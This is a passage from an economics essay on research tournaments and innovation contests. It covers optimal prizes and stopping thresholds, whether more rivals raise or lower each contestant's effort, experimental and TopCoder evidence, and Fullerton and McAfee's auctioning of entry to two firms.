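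A tournament can overshoot the first-best quality of 80 or fall short of it. One firm may keep searching after the other has found something excellent, so that the sponsor pays for quality worth less than it cost. Or both firms may reach the deadline with nothing good. A larger prize raises the threshold, which makes overshooting more common and falling short rarer. Taylor found that the best-designed tournament balances the two. Ozdenoren and Erkurt sum up his advice to the sponsor as "aim short", meaning that the sponsor's best threshold is below the first-best quality.

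In the example, a prize of about 30 would make both firms keep drawing until they reach 80. But another draw by a firm that already has 80 is worth 2 to the sponsor only if the rival has nothing better. Two times in three the rival has also reached 80, so the draw is worth only about 1.1 on average. Since a draw costs 2, the firm should have stopped sooner. At 70, another draw is worth 4.5 to the sponsor if the rival is below 70 and 1.5 on average if the rival has reached it. The rival reaches that level 83% of the time, so the overall average is 2, the cost of a draw. That makes 70 the right threshold for two firms that can't see each other's results, and a prize of 16 produces it.

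Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 raises the chance that the winning design is below 80 from 11% to 20%. It also cuts research costs from 13.4 to 11.1, and this saving slightly outweighs the loss in design quality. When Fullerton and colleagues write that Taylor's sponsor can inspire "an efficient amount of research effort", they can only mean efficient for firms that search separately, because the tournament's surplus of 76.8 is still 3.2 below the first best.

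Later contest designs recover that loss by letting one firm's success end the search for everyone. Benkert and Letina (2020), in *Designing Dynamic Research Contests*, let the sponsor stop the contest in any period. The sponsor pays every contestant a constant amount per period until it stops the contest, then awards a final prize. Each period of delay costs the sponsor money, so it has a reason to stop once it has a good enough design. They show that this contest is optimal for the sponsor and achieves the first best. However, the sponsor must learn about good results as they arrive, whereas Taylor's sponsor can wait for the deadline.

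### What the result depends on

The fee calculation assumes that the firms are identical. If one firm can search more cheaply than the other, a fee that the weaker firm is just willing to pay leaves the stronger one with a rent. The sponsor's gain is then less than total surplus, and the sponsor may distort the contest to capture the difference. The sponsor also has to make sure that the right firms enter, a problem that Fullerton and McAfee later took up.

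Taylor also assumes that everyone knows the distribution of quality. The firms could make their decisions with less information, because the distribution affects neither the share of results they should accept nor their expected research costs, just as with unlimited search. The sponsor could therefore work out the right fee without knowing the distribution, but Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that it must know the distribution to choose the prize. The efficient prize would rise if exceptional designs became more common while the average stayed the same, but not if every design became more valuable by the same amount.

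The firms must also keep their results private. Rieck (2010), in *Information Disclosure in Innovation Contests*, compares a contest in which progress is private with one in which it is public. Disclosure raises the firms' expected profit and lowers the sponsor's. Rieck also finds that firms may choose to reveal their progress, so a sponsor can't assume they will keep it private.

Firms must believe that the sponsor will pay the prize even when the best design is poor, and that it will refuse to buy designs outside the contest. A firm with a design worth 99 to the sponsor might prefer to bargain for more than 16. In *Prizes and Lemons*, Ding and Wolfstetter (2009) study a sponsor that cannot promise to turn such a firm away. The contest may then attract the weaker designs while firms with the best ones bypass it. Ding and Wolfstetter still find that the best fixed-prize tournament is more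 profitable for the sponsor than the best auction.

Finally, the firms must be able and willing to pay the fee in advance. In the example, a firm that pays the 2.46 fee, uses all five draws and doesn't win loses 12.46, more than three-quarters of the prize. A large defence contractor can spread such losses over many contests, but a start-up may not have the cash, and a cautious firm would demand a lower fee. Fullerton and colleagues warn that tournaments with too many competitors or too long a deadline could bankrupt some of the firms the sponsor hopes to attract, even if there is no fee.

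## Whether each contestant tries less as the field grows

Taylor claims that each firm searches less when another rival enters. This is true in the five-draw tournament with a prize of 16, but with a prize of 200 each firm searches more, because its threshold for stopping rises from 93.2 with two firms to 94.9 with three and 95.6 with four. Taylor ruled this out because he omitted a term from his algebra.

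### Stopping or drawing again

As before, a is the chance that a single draw falls below the threshold, and A = a^T is the chance that all T of a firm's draws do. Economists call a the acceptance quantile. A firm with a = 0.9 accepts only the best 10% of results. Suppose all n firms use the same threshold, and one firm's best result so far is exactly at that threshold.

If the firm stops, it wins only if all n − 1 rivals have missed the threshold, which has probability A^(n − 1). If it draws again, it clears the threshold with probability 1 − a. At least one of the n firms clears the threshold with probability 1 − A^n, and the winner is then one of those that cleared it. By symmetry, each firm is equally likely to be that winner, so each clears the threshold and wins with probability (1 − A^n)/n. Each firm clears the threshold with probability 1 − A, so a firm that has cleared it wins with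 probability (1 − A^n)/(n(1 − A)).

At the threshold, the extra chance of winning is worth exactly the cost of a draw:

c/W = (1 − a)[(1 − a^(Tn))/(n(1 − a^T)) − a^(T(n − 1))].

With n = 2, this reduces to the earlier equation for two firms. The table gives its solution for firms that may draw twice.

| Firms | a when a draw costs 1% of the prize | a when a draw costs 20% of the prize |
|---|---|---|
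| 2 | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.924 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.958 | – |
| 28 | 0.967 | – |
| 50 | 0.946 | – |
| 60 | 0.667 | – |
| 100 | 0 | – |

When a draw costs 1% of the prize, two firms each hold out for a result so good that both of a firm's draws fall short about 81% of the time. A firm whose first draw just reaches that threshold therefore wins 81% of the time if it stops. Beating the threshold would raise its chance to 90%, but only one draw in ten does so, so a second draw adds about 1 percentage point, which only matches its cost. If a third firm joins and all three use the same threshold, stopping wins only 65% of the time, while beating the threshold wins 82%. A second draw is then worth 1.7% of the prize and still costs 1%, so all three firms hold out for a better result.

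When draws are expensive, a firm at the threshold is much less likely to win by stopping than when draws are cheap. With two firms, it wins 23.0% of the time if it stops and 61.5% if it clears the threshold. A third firm lowers these chances to 5.3% and 42.8%. Clearing the threshold then adds 37.5 percentage points instead of 38.5, so another draw is no longer quite worth its cost and the firms accept slightly worse results.

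Comparing the equations for two and three firms shows that a third firm raises the threshold if each of the first two failed to reach it more than a quarter of the time, and lowers it if they failed less often. With two draws each, the threshold rises when a draw costs less than 18.75% of the prize. With five draws, the limit is about 9.1%. In the tournament where a draw costs 2, a third firm would therefore raise the threshold if the prize were above about 22, but the prize was 16, so it lowers the threshold.

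### The term Taylor left out

Taylor worked out the effect of n on the threshold in a technical appendix. He counted the loss from sharing the prize among more claimants but left out the new rival's effect on the results that a firm has to beat. Ozdenoren and Erkurt restore this second effect. Treating n as a continuous variable, they find that the threshold rises with n when

V · ln(1/A) > (W/n²)(1 − A^n),

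where V is a firm's rent. The right-hand side is the dilution of the prize, since W/n² is the rate at which an equal share W/n shrinks as n grows. The left-hand side is the term that Taylor omitted. A firm that stops at the threshold relies on every rival having missed, and ln(1/A) measures how quickly additional rivals erode that chance. The more rent a firm has at stake, the more reason it has to draw again.

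Suppose three firms have two draws each and compete for a prize of 100. If a draw costs 1, each firm's rent is 31.4 and the omitted term (5.0) exceeds the dilution (4.2), so the threshold rises as the field grows. If a draw costs 20, the rent is only 4.0 and the omitted term (6.1) is smaller than the dilution (11.0), so the threshold falls. With unlimited draws, the rent is zero and only dilution remains, so another rival always lowers the threshold.

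Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor independently found the same omission in a June 2026 working paper, *The neglected encouragement effect in small-scale research tournaments*. Taylor appears to have helped correct his own 1995 result, since the reference list in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's paper gives the name C. R. Taylor for both works. In the working paper's model, time runs continuously and results arrive at random moments. The omitted term appears there as a "reduced-safety effect", because stopping on a result at the threshold becomes less safe. The two corrections agree, because Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formula approaches the working paper's as the number of draws grows and the cost of using them all stays the same.

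Both teams also prove that the threshold is single-peaked in n, meaning that it may rise at first but never rises again once it starts to fall. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that wherever dilution and the omitted term are equal, a further increase in n makes dilution the larger of the two, so the threshold can turn only once, from rising to falling. For some costs, every new rival lowers the threshold.

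However large a field one chooses, draws can be cheap enough for the threshold to keep rising up to that number. When they are very cheap, the share of results that a firm accepts is roughly

√(2c/(TW(n − 1))),

so a firm with four times as many rivals accepts only half as large a share. But at any positive cost the threshold eventually falls, because entry also uses up the rents that made the firms choosy.

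With a longer deadline, the threshold peaks at a smaller number of firms. When a draw costs 1% of the prize, the peak is at 28 firms if each may draw twice and at 12 if each may draw five times. In Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor's model, the peak moves towards a single firm as the deadline lengthens, so in a long enough contest every added rival discourages search.

Another rival can raise the threshold even when contestants cannot return to earlier results. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show this with employers who lose every candidate they turn down. In their example, the employer who makes the best hire wins a prize, and each can interview up to two applicants for free. With two employers, each accepts the first applicant only if that person is in the top 38%. With three, the cutoff is the top 31%. Turning down the first applicant is risky because the second may be worse, but a mediocre hire is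 less likely to win against more rivals.

### How far free entry goes

If the sponsor charges no fee and entrants pay only for their draws, firms keep entering until the number of firms times the cost of a draw (nc) equals the prize (W). The threshold is then zero and each firm draws once, like the eight firms competing for a prize of 16. If a draw costs 1% of the prize, 100 firms enter. Taylor's claim fails when the field grows from two firms to three, but he was right that each firm searches less under free entry than in a field of two.

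The decline is also larger than the rise before it. With two draws allowed, a firm makes 1 + a draws on average, which is 1.90 with two firms, 1.97 at the peak and 1 under free entry. The average has little room to rise because no firm can draw more than twice, although firms accept only 3.3% of first results at the peak, compared with 10.3% when there are two firms.

A fixed entry cost can stop entry long before the threshold collapses. Suppose the prize is 200, a draw costs 2, and each firm must also spend f = 4 to take part. With 25 firms, each expects to make 4.07 before paying the entry cost, and with 26 only 3.76, so 25 enter under free entry. Their acceptance quantile is 0.967, compared with 0.897 for two firms, so each searches harder than it would against one rival.

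We can't tell from these figures whether 25 firms are too many. In the one-draw contest, a large prize attracted too many entrants even though nobody could reduce their effort. This can also happen when rivals make each other work harder. In the five-draw tournament with a prize of 200, the third firm makes the others choosier and improves the average best design by 2.9, but it adds 9.6 to research costs, so total surplus falls by 6.7. Entry can therefore be excessive even if Taylor's premise about effort is false, though the case is stronger where the premise holds.

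### When luck decides close contests

In other contests, people choose how hard to work, and luck then raises or lowers each person's result. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) study how the number of rivals affects effort in these contests in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*. Their contestants are equally able and make the same effort in equilibrium, so the luckiest one wins.

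A little more effort changes the result only for a contestant who would otherwise have tied with the best rival. Since everyone works equally hard, a tie means having the same luck as the luckiest rival. Let f(x) be the density of luck, which measures how common luck of level x is (and has nothing to do with the entry cost f), and let M be the best luck among the n − 1 rivals. Each contestant works until

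marginal cost of effort = W × the average value of f(M).

As the number of contestants grows, the luckiest rival tends to have better luck. If very good luck is rare, few contestants can match that rival's luck, so close finishes become less likely and everyone works less. If good luck is more common than bad, close finishes become more likely and everyone works more. If every level of luck is equally common, the number of rivals doesn't affect how hard each contestant works.

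The table shows the size of these effects when the cost of effort rises with the square of effort and luck varies enough for an equilibrium to exist. In the first three rows, the probability density of luck is a straight line from the worst possible luck to the best. The last row uses a heavy-tailed distribution from Ryvkin and Drugov's paper, with half of all draws below 1 and one in a hundred above 99. Each row is scaled so that a contestant's effort in a field of two equals 100.

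| Distribution of luck | Each of 2 | Each of 3 | Each of 4 | Total for 2 | Total for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good luck more common than bad | 100 | 120 | 129 | 200 | 514 |
| All levels equally common | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Good luck rarer than bad | 100 | 80 | 69 | 200 | 274 |
| Heavy tail | 100 | 50 | 30 | 200 | 120 |

With the heavy tail, four contestants together do less work than two. Ryvkin and Drugov explain such cases by the hazard rate of luck, which is the density at a given level divided by the chance of exceeding that level. When the hazard rate falls as luck improves, someone with very good luck is likely to be far ahead of the next person, so a little extra effort rarely changes who wins. Total effort then falls as the field grows, if the cost of effort rises no faster than the square of effort. When the hazard rate rises as luck improves, total effort grows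 with the field if the cost rises at least as fast as the square. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, so with quadratic costs total effort is the same however many people enter.

A sponsor who cares only about total effort never has too many contestants in a lottery contest, but should limit the field when luck is heavy-tailed. Ryvkin and Drugov cite evidence that the value of inventions has a heavy tail, so this second case is relevant to research contests. However, a research sponsor usually wants the best invention rather than the most effort, and a heavy tail also makes it more likely that one more contestant will produce something exceptional.

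The lottery contest is equivalent to a tournament in which luck multiplies effort and follows one particular distribution. In the earlier lottery example, each contestant tried less as more people entered because of the kind of luck built into the raffle, and with a different kind of luck individual effort could have risen. Ryvkin and Drugov conclude that for every prediction about how competition affects individual or total effort, some distribution of luck reverses it.

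They do find a regularity like the one in search contests. If the density of luck has a single peak, individual effort has at most one peak as n grows. If the density is also symmetric, like a bell curve, each contestant works exactly as hard in a field of three as in a field of two, and effort declines only from the fourth contestant onwards. An experiment that compared pairs with groups of three could therefore find no effect of competition even if large groups would show a substantial one.

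When contestants don't know how many rivals they face, they can try harder as the expected field grows, even if they would always try less against a larger known field. In a lottery contest where each potential entrant joins with the same probability, individual effort first rises and then falls as that probability increases. A higher probability encourages effort by making it less likely that a contestant will be the only entrant and need no effort to win, but it also makes a crowded field more likely, which discourages effort.

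### Experiments with different kinds of luck

List, Van Soest and colleagues (2014), in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, tested whether the distribution of luck determines how people respond to more rivals. In their theory, each contestant tries harder as the field grows if good luck is common, and less hard if it is rare.

A laboratory suits this test because the experimenter can choose how luck is distributed. List and colleagues used three distributions, which correspond to the first three kinds of luck in the table above. In the first, all levels of luck were equally common. In the second, good luck was more common than bad, and in the third it was rarer. According to Ryvkin and Drugov, individual effort changed as the theory predicts for each distribution, and total effort rose with the number of players in all three.

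List and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They could not choose the distribution of luck outside the laboratory, so they used biological models to help work out which prediction applied. In the published version, they report substantial support for the theory in both the laboratory and the field.

The laboratory results are the stronger evidence about cause, because changing only the distribution of luck separates its effect from other reasons people might dislike a crowd. The field test also depends on the biological models being right. Neither result supports a general rule that people give up when they have more rivals. All three laboratory distributions had rising hazard rates, so the experiment could not show whether total effort falls when luck has a heavy tail. In 2020 Ryvkin and Drugov knew of no other experiment that varied the distribution of luck. Most laboratory studies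 of tournaments had used either a lottery or evenly spread luck, and had therefore built one particular response into the game.

### Strong and weak contestants

In the models so far, contestants are equally able, but in an open contest a new rival may discourage a weak contestant and motivate a strong one. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, looked for this difference in 755 programming contests with 2,775 contestants. The contestants wrote software to solve algorithmic problems, and the organisers assigned them to contests at random.

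Random assignment matters because contestants who choose for themselves may avoid large fields or seek them out. If weaker programmers preferred crowded contests, for example, average performance there would be lower even if nobody reacted to the crowd. With random assignment, chance determines whether contestants of the same skill face larger or smaller fields.

Boudreau and colleagues found that most contestants performed worse when they had more rivals, while the most skilled performed better. An average over all contestants would have shown discouragement and hidden the improvement among the most skilled.

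An all-pay auction in which people know their own skill but not their rivals' can produce this pattern. Let skill s be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let a unit of effort cost 1/s, so that it costs a more skilled person less. If more skilled contestants always make more effort, a contestant of skill s beats all n − 1 rivals with probability s^(n − 1). Matching the effort of someone slightly more skilled raises that probability at the rate (n − 1)s^(n − 2). In equilibrium the gain must equal the cost of the extra effort, which gives

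effort = W · ((n − 1)/n) · s^n.

With W = 125, the efforts are as follows.

| Skill | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 4 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 56.4 | 71.4 | 76.4 | 67.4 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

A contestant with skill 0.5 beats one random rival half the time but beats nine only about once in 500 contests, so there is almost no point in trying. A contestant with skill 0.95 is still likely to beat two or three rivals, but one of them may now be nearly as good, so the contestant has to try harder to stay ahead. The weakest contestants barely change their effort, because they were making almost none to begin with.

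In this model, adding a rival to a field of n raises the effort only of contestants with skill above 1 − 1/n². Going from two contestants to three raises effort only among the top quarter, and going from ten to eleven raises it only among the top 1%. Even the best contestants may therefore try less in a very large field.

The programming contests measured performance, which depends on effort but also on how people handle pressure. Someone who writes worse code against more opponents may be trying just as hard and taking bigger risks. The difference between effort and performance may not matter much to a sponsor, who uses only the code. A sponsor who needs only the best program would also care far more about the improvement among the most skilled contestants than about the decline among the rest, most of whom were unlikely to win.

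## Whether more independent attempts make up for lower effort

A sponsor who will use only the best entry can gain from a larger field even if each contestant does less work, because any new contestant may find something exceptional. This is the main objection to limiting entry, and sponsors have long acted on it. In 1418 the office in charge of Florence's new cathedral invited anyone to propose a way of building the dome. It received more than a dozen designs and chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) point out in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* that sponsors who open their contests like this go against most economists' advice, and ask why they do it. An earlier version of their study, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, traces the case for open entry to Jewkes and colleagues, who concluded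 in 1959 that "safety would seem to lie in numbers and variety of attack".

### Less effort but a wider search

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, model both the gain from more independent attempts and the loss from lower effort. The quality of an entry depends on the contestant's expertise, effort and luck. The full model is hard to solve, so they study three kinds of problem in which one or another of these factors doesn't matter.

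In an "ideation" problem, such as designing a new ring binder, nobody knows what the sponsor will like. The contestants are equally able, and each submits one entry. Effort x adds θ ln x to an entry's quality, so θ measures how much effort helps. The sponsor's taste adds or subtracts a random amount with spread μ. Terwiesch and Xu assume this amount follows a Gumbel distribution, so the best of n draws is on average μ ln n higher than a single draw.

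With effort costing 1 a unit, each contestant's effort is θ/μ times the lottery formula, W(n − 1)/n². An increase in n therefore changes the expected quality of the best entry at the rate

μ/n − θ(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)).

The first term is the gain from a wider search and the second is the loss from lower effort. Suppose θ and μ are both 10. Going from two contestants to ten cuts each contestant's effort by 64%, which takes 10.2 points off every entry. But the best of ten draws of luck is 16.1 points better than the best of two, so the winning entry improves by 5.9 points.

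If μ is at least as large as θ, the gain from more independent attempts outweighs the loss from lower effort at any number of contestants. The proofs in Terwiesch and Xu's *Electronic Companion* (2008) assume that μ ≥ θ so that nobody expects to lose by entering. If θ is larger than μ, effort has increasing returns, and entry stops by itself at θ/(θ − μ) contestants, as in Corcoran's model. The rate above is still positive at that number, so the sponsor would benefit from one more contestant.

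In a "trial-and-error" problem, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, contestants run experiments and submit their best result. Each decides at the start how many to run. A contestant's chance of winning equals their share of all the experiments, which makes this a lottery contest. Ten experiments are worth the same to the sponsor whether one person runs them all or two people split them. Total effort in a lottery contest rises with every entrant, so the expected quality of the best result rises too.

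Terwiesch and Xu conclude that, for both kinds of problem, a sponsor who wants only the best entry should let everyone in. A sponsor who cares about the average entry should not, because average quality falls as the field grows.

The third kind of problem is routine engineering, where luck plays no part and contestants differ in expertise. Terwiesch and Xu thought that everyone works less in a larger field, and that open entry is guaranteed to be best only if expertise varies enough relative to the return on effort. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found a mistake in the earlier derivation. As in the all-pay auction with private skills, the most able contestants may work harder when more rivals enter. Open entry is therefore best in more cases than Terwiesch and Xu thought. In one example, the sponsor's profit keeps rising with the number of contestants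 even though expertise varies only three-fifths as much as the original condition required.

### Who pays for the wider search

Terwiesch and Xu's sponsor counts the value of the best entry minus the prize, and leaves out the contestants' costs. That choice of standard matters. Take the lottery contest with a prize of 125, an entry cost of 5 and experiments that cost 1 each, and suppose the best of m experiments is worth 125 × ln m to the sponsor. (For that value, Terwiesch and Xu's formula makes 125 the sponsor's best prize.)

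Free entry brings five contestants, who run 100 experiments in total, while three would run 83.3. The two additional contestants improve the best result by 22.8, and the sponsor prefers to have them because it pays 125 either way. But they also raise total spending by 26.7, from 98.3 to 125, so total surplus falls by 3.9. The contestants bear the whole loss through lower rents.

Terwiesch and Xu also find that this sponsor should charge no entry fee for ideation and trial-and-error problems. Their proof sets the fixed entry cost at zero, which matters in the example. With a fee of 8.9, three contestants would enter and pay the sponsor a total of 26.7, more than the 22.8 it loses by doing without the other two. When entry has a fixed cost, a sponsor who can collect fees may prefer a smaller field even if it cares only about the best result.

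### Why two searchers can beat a hundred

In the trial-and-error model, contestants commit to all their experiments in advance. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that if contestants instead see each result before paying for the next experiment, and can run as many as they like, two contestants are best for the sponsor whatever the distribution of quality. In this case contestants spend the whole prize on search, so two contestants also maximize total surplus.

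Suppose the prize equals the cost of 100 draws, so W = 100c. With n contestants, each accepts only a result in the top n%, and together they make 100 draws on average. The last column of the table gives the expected quantile of the winning result, where 0.99 means better than 99% of possible results.

| Contestants | Results each accepts | Average draws by each | Expected quantile of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
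| 2 | top 2% | 50 | 0.9933 |
| 3 | top 3% | 33.3 | 0.9925 |
| 5 | top 5% | 20 | 0.9917 |
| 10 | top 10% | 10 | 0.9909 |
| 100 | any | 1 | 0.9901 |

The total cost is the same in every row, but the best result gets worse as the number of contestants rises. If a hundred people draw once each, there is a 13% chance that none of them gets a result in the top 2%, whereas two people who keep drawing until they each get one are certain to end with such a result.

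The proof compares two fields that have the same prize but differ in size by one contestant. Suppose one field has three contestants and the other has two. Every result submitted in either field lies in the top 3%, so quality can be measured by a number u that runs from 0 at the bottom of that range to 1 at the top. In the field of three, results are spread evenly over the whole range, so all three fall below u with probability u³. In the field of two, contestants submit only results in the top 2%, so their results are spread evenly from one-third to 1. Each falls below u with probability t = (3u − 1)/2, and both do with probability t².

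Rearranging gives u = (t + t + 1)/3, so u is the average of t, t and 1. An average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, which here is the cube root of t², so u³ is at least t². Three contestants are therefore at least as likely as two to all fall short of any quality level the sponsor hopes for. At u = 2/3, for example, all three fall short 30% of the time, while with two contestants both fall short 25% of the time. The same argument works for four contestants against three, and for each contestant added after that.

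The proof holds for any distribution of quality, because a higher quantile is always a better result. The distribution does affect how much the sponsor gains from a small field. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the expected best result is only 0.3 points higher with two contestants than with a hundred. If quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 50, the expected best is 271 with two contestants and 259 with a hundred.

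A contest needs at least two contestants to give anyone a reason to search. By the same argument, a single searcher who kept drawing until they got a top 1% result would do even better, with an expected quantile of 0.995. But a lone contestant wins the prize with any result, so they would stop after one draw.

### When time or attempts run out

Two patient searchers take longer than a hundred hasty ones, which may be too long for a sponsor with a deadline. If a draw takes a week and everyone works at the same time, the hundred hasty searchers finish in a week, while the sponsor waits about 75 weeks on average for both patient searchers to finish.

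If each contestant can draw at most T times, two contestants can make at most 2T draws, however large the prize. This limit matters most when a few results are far better than the rest. Suppose quality is at least 25, averages 50 and exceeds any level x above 25 with probability (25/x)². One result in a hundred is then above 250, and one in ten thousand is above 2,500. Each draw costs 2. In the first three rows of the table, contestants may draw up to five times, and the prize is so large that nearly everyone uses all five draws.

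| Contestants | Total draws | Expected best | Total cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, up to five draws each | 10 | 142 | 20 | 122 |
| 3, up to five draws each | 15 | 173 | 30 | 143 |
| 20, up to five draws each | 100 | 444 | 200 | 244 |
| 2, no limit, prize of 200 | 100 on average | 471 | 200 | 271 |

With the limit, three contestants do better than two, and twenty do far better than three. A smaller prize would make two contestants stop earlier after good results, but that could save at most 16 in costs, which is less than the advantage of having three. Without the limit, two contestants do better than twenty for the same total cost.

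Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove a general version of this for Pareto distributions, the family this example belongs to. For any field size, a heavy enough upper tail makes some larger field optimal. As the tail gets heavier, the expected best result becomes nearly proportional to the number of draws, and the cost of the draws becomes small by comparison. The sponsor then wants as many draws as possible. Because n contestants can make at most nT draws, the sponsor can get more only by admitting more contestants. With a longer deadline, the tail has to be heavier before a third contestant is worth having.

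A limit on attempts per contestant doesn't by itself justify a larger field. In the five-draw tournament with evenly spread quality, two firms produced more surplus than three because their ten draws already came close to the maximum of 100. In the one-draw contest, which has the tightest possible limit, 25 contestants was the best number when quality followed an exponential distribution. A sponsor therefore needs to know how many serious attempts each contestant has time for and how much better than the rest an exceptional result might be.

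### Evidence from software contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani measured both effects using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Several hundred programmers typically registered for an event, and the company divided them into virtual rooms of no more than 20. Everyone in the same skill division had 75 minutes to work on the same three problems, but each programmer competed mainly against the others in the room. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. They counted each problem in each room as a separate contest, which gave them 9,661 contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007.

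Room sizes varied partly because registrations rarely divided evenly by 20 and some people registered but didn't turn up. The no-shows didn't know the problems or their rivals, so they could not have been avoiding a difficult room. TopCoder assigned programmers to rooms at random from 2004 but had tried other methods before, so Boudreau and colleagues also adjusted for the skill ratings in each room. As a check, they followed individual programmers from event to event and found almost the same average effect, though the estimate was less precise.

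The table shows how one more competitor changed the scores in a room. TopCoder's problem designers had classified each problem by the areas of knowledge it drew on, such as geometry or graph theory.

| Change in points | All problems | One area of knowledge | Several areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by about 8%. The change in the best score, −0.9, was too small to distinguish from zero. Strong performances suffered more than average ones: the 90th percentile of individual scores fell by 9.4 points for each additional competitor. Without the benefit of another attempt, the best score would probably have fallen by a similar amount, so the extra attempt nearly offset the decline in individual performance.

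Whether more attempts made up for lower effort depended on the problem. Problems that drew on a single area of knowledge usually had a standard solution. In one, programmers had to work out how many overlapping playing cards could be stacked to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 who submitted an answer got it right. Other problems combined several areas. In one of these, programmers needed geometry, graph theory and mathematics to work out the chance of scoring in a basketball game, and only 47 of the 338 who opened it solved it. Adding a competitor lowered the best score on single-area problems but raised it on those that combined areas, because on the latter programmers tried different approaches and also seemed less discouraged by having more rivals.

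The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The gain of 2.2 points is less certain, because Boudreau and colleagues don't report a margin of error for it. The number of areas is also an indirect measure of uncertainty. Scores varied more on problems that drew on several areas, but there was only weak evidence that the favourite won less often on them.

The large fall at the 90th percentile seems to conflict with the later study by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in which the most skilled programmers did better against more rivals. But the later study grouped programmers by skill, while the earlier one ranked scores, and a programmer of middling skill can score high on a good day. Boudreau and colleagues also warn that the scoring system may have produced part of the pattern, since low scores can't fall below zero.

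These results fit the idea that larger fields help when each contestant has few attempts, because 75 minutes leaves little time to try a second approach. But 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study can't show whether two contestants would have done better than 15, or 200 better than 20. It also doesn't account for what contestants give up to compete. On a problem that spans several areas, another programmer spends up to 75 minutes and raises the best score by about two points. That benefits a sponsor who doesn't pay for the time, but it may still lower total surplus.

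The study also did not measure how heavy the upper tail of quality was, or vary the number of attempts each programmer could make. In August 2026, Ozdenoren and Erkurt still described the link between these two factors and the best number of contestants as a prediction to test on procurement and innovation data.

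## Fullerton and McAfee: two contestants, chosen by auction

A larger field helps a sponsor when each contestant has time for only a few attempts. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) consider firms that can do as much research as they are willing to pay for. The sponsor can then get the same number of attempts from two firms as from twenty, and each firm after the second adds an entry cost. Fullerton and McAfee also drop Taylor's assumption that the firms are identical, so the sponsor has to decide which firms to admit as well as how many. They recommend admitting two, chosen by an auction in which the losers also pay.

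### How research becomes a raffle

Each firm that enters pays the fixed cost f and then decides how much research to do. A unit of research costs firm i an amount cᵢ, which differs between firms. Each unit works like one draw from the same distribution of quality, and each firm submits its best draw. The firms choose their number of draws in advance, with no upper limit, whereas Taylor's firms could stop after a good result.

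Suppose one firm makes 60 draws and its rival makes 40. Each of the 100 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins 60% of the time. Because a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total draws, the tournament is a lottery contest, like Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error problem. Here too, the quality of the best design depends only on the total number of draws.

Let Z be the total amount of research, C the sum of the entrants' unit costs, and s one firm's share of the research. As in the earlier lottery contest, the firm stops when another unit would add only as much to its expected prize as it costs:

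W(1 − s)/Z = cᵢ, or 1 − s = cᵢZ/W.

The shares of n firms add up to 1, so the values of 1 − s add up to n − 1. Adding the equations for all the firms gives

Z = W(n − 1)/C.

A firm with share s expects to win sW and spends s(1 − s)W on research, so its rent is Ws² − f.

If two firms have unit costs of 1 and 1.5, the lower-cost firm does 60% of the research and wins 60% of the time. A third firm would do research only if its unit cost were less than the sum of the other two firms' costs. Fullerton and McAfee (1996) prove in the technical appendix to a draft of the paper that any group of entrants has exactly one equilibrium, in which the firms with the lowest costs do all the research.

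### What 100 units of research cost

Suppose each firm pays 1 for a unit of research, f is 5, and the sponsor wants 100 units in total. Two firms together spend half the prize on research, while five together spend four-fifths of it. The sponsor therefore needs a larger prize when it admits fewer firms.

| Firms | Prize needed | Highest fee each firm would pay | Net cost with the fee | Cost without a fee |
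|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 45 | 110 | 200 |
| 3 | 150 | 11.7 | 115 | 150 |
| 4 | 133.3 | 3.3 | 120 | 133.3 |
| 5 | 125 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

Under free entry, five firms compete for 125, as before. Two firms competing for 200 would each keep a rent of 45, which the sponsor can now collect as a fee. The sponsor pays out 200, takes back 90 and gets its research for 110. Compared with free entry, it saves 15, the amount the other three firms would have spent on entering.

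With the fee, the sponsor's total cost with n firms is 100 + 5n. A single firm would bring the cost down to 105, but without a rival it would have no incentive to put in effort.

Without the fee, limiting the field to two costs the sponsor more than any other choice in the table. The sponsor pays 200 for research that free entry would supply for 125, and the firms keep 90 of that as rent. Total surplus is still higher with two firms than with five, because two firms use up 110 in resources and five use up 125. But a sponsor who cares about its own gain does better to let everyone in unless it can charge for places.

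### When the firms have different costs

Suppose two firms pay 1 for a unit of research and a third pays 1.2. If the sponsor admits all three, it must offer a prize of 160 to get 100 units. The weaker firm does 25 of those units and expects a profit of 5 after its entry cost, so it will pay a fee of at most 5. If every firm pays that fee, the sponsor collects 15 and its net cost is 145. With only the two stronger firms, its net cost would be 110.

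Of the extra 35, the third firm's entry cost accounts for 5, and another 5 arises because 25 units of research now cost 1.2 each instead of 1. The remaining 25 is rent for the stronger firms, which each expect to make 17.5 before the fee, because the sponsor can't charge them more than 5 without losing the weaker one.

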